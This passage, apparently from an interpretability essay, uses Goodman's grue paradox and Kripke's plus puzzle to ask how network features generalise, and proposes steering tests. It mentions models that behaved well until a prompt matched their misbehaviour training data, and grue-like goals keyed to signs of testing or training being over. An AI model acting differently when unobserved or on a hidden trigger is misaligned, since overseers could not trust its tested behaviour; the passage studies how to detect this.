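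Goodman's own answer was *entrenchment*. People have made many predictions using "green", or other words for the same class of things, and hardly any using "grue". When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well but conflict, Goodman favors the one with the better entrenched terms.

A feature-based prior gives much the same answer, but it relies on a network's training instead of the history of a language. If distinguishing green helped the network on many training examples, and distinguishing grue never helped any further, the network should have a feature for green and none for grue, so the prior would favour green.

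*Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (Dorst, 2014) reports that many philosophers object to entrenchment because they find the history of a word too accidental to support a prediction, and because they think Goodman described our habits without justifying them. The second objection is much weaker for networks. A researcher wants to know how a network will generalise, not how it ought to, so they need an accurate description of its habits.

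Dorst's own objection applies better to networks. He argues that facts about entrenchment are no easier to discover than facts about which classes matter in nature. Goodman attached entrenchment to the class of things a word picks out, but every use of "green" so far has fitted both green and grue. Dorst connects this with a puzzle that Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein. Someone who has never added a number as large as 57 might have used "plus" to mean a function that gives 5 whenever either number is 57 or more, and you could not tell this from their past sums. Likewise, every training example that activated a "green" direction was also grue, so a label based on those examples doesn't establish how the feature will respond to new inputs, which is what a prediction depends on.

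"Grue" is also sometimes the better choice. *Goodman's Paradox* describes imaginary cases where it is reasonable to project "grue" but not "green" because of what people already know. Dubiński and colleagues' models provide a real case. They behaved well until a prompt resembled the data in which they had learned to misbehave, so a rule that always favoured the unconditional description would have been wrong about them. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (1965) gives further counterexamples, some to the whole theory and some to parts of it.

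A network has one advantage over a language here. Dorst recounts that Barker and Achinstein tried to distinguish "green" from "grue" by pointing out that one patch of paint can represent green, while grue needs two. Goodman replied that black and white cross-hatching could represent grue in a single picture, and that only custom makes this seem odd. Researchers who look for features along single directions make a similar choice about what counts as one feature. But a network, like a linear probe, can read a property that lies along a single direction more easily than one that needs a condition. This difference depends on how the network works rather than on what its observers are used to, so it supports using features over words, although the SAE's design still affects which directions end up in the dictionary.

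### Testing the features by steering

Jackson proposed in 1975 to rule out "grue" by asking whether the emeralds in the evidence, all examined before t, would still have been grue if nobody had examined them by then. They would still have been green, and so not grue. The grue hypothesis fails because its supporting evidence depends on when people happened to look. This argument relies on knowing that examining an emerald doesn't change its colour.

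Researchers can make the comparison in a network by showing it the same green object with and without signs that training is over, and checking whether the "green" feature responds the same way. They can then add the feature's direction to the activations under both conditions and see whether the agent heads for green things each time.

Steering of this kind also produces new evidence. In the deleted-coin example, the unchanged behaviour followed from the unchanged activations, but we can't deduce from those activations what the agent would do if someone added a coin direction to an earlier layer. If the agent turned towards the place where the coin would be, and this had a probability of 0.8 for an agent that pursues coins and 0.2 for one that doesn't, the odds in favour of the wall would fall from 8:1 to 2:1. Both probabilities have to take into account the activations already seen, or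 the same evidence will be counted twice again.

A successful test still leaves some doubt about what the feature does. Steering can change a network's representation of its surroundings as well as its goals, as with the feature for reward models liking chocolate. Strong steering can also put the activations into a state that never occurs in normal use. And researchers can only compare conditions they have thought of, while a grue-like goal could depend on any condition. It makes sense to start with conditions the network has features for, such as signs that someone is testing it, because a goal that depends on a condition the network can't detect could never change what it does.
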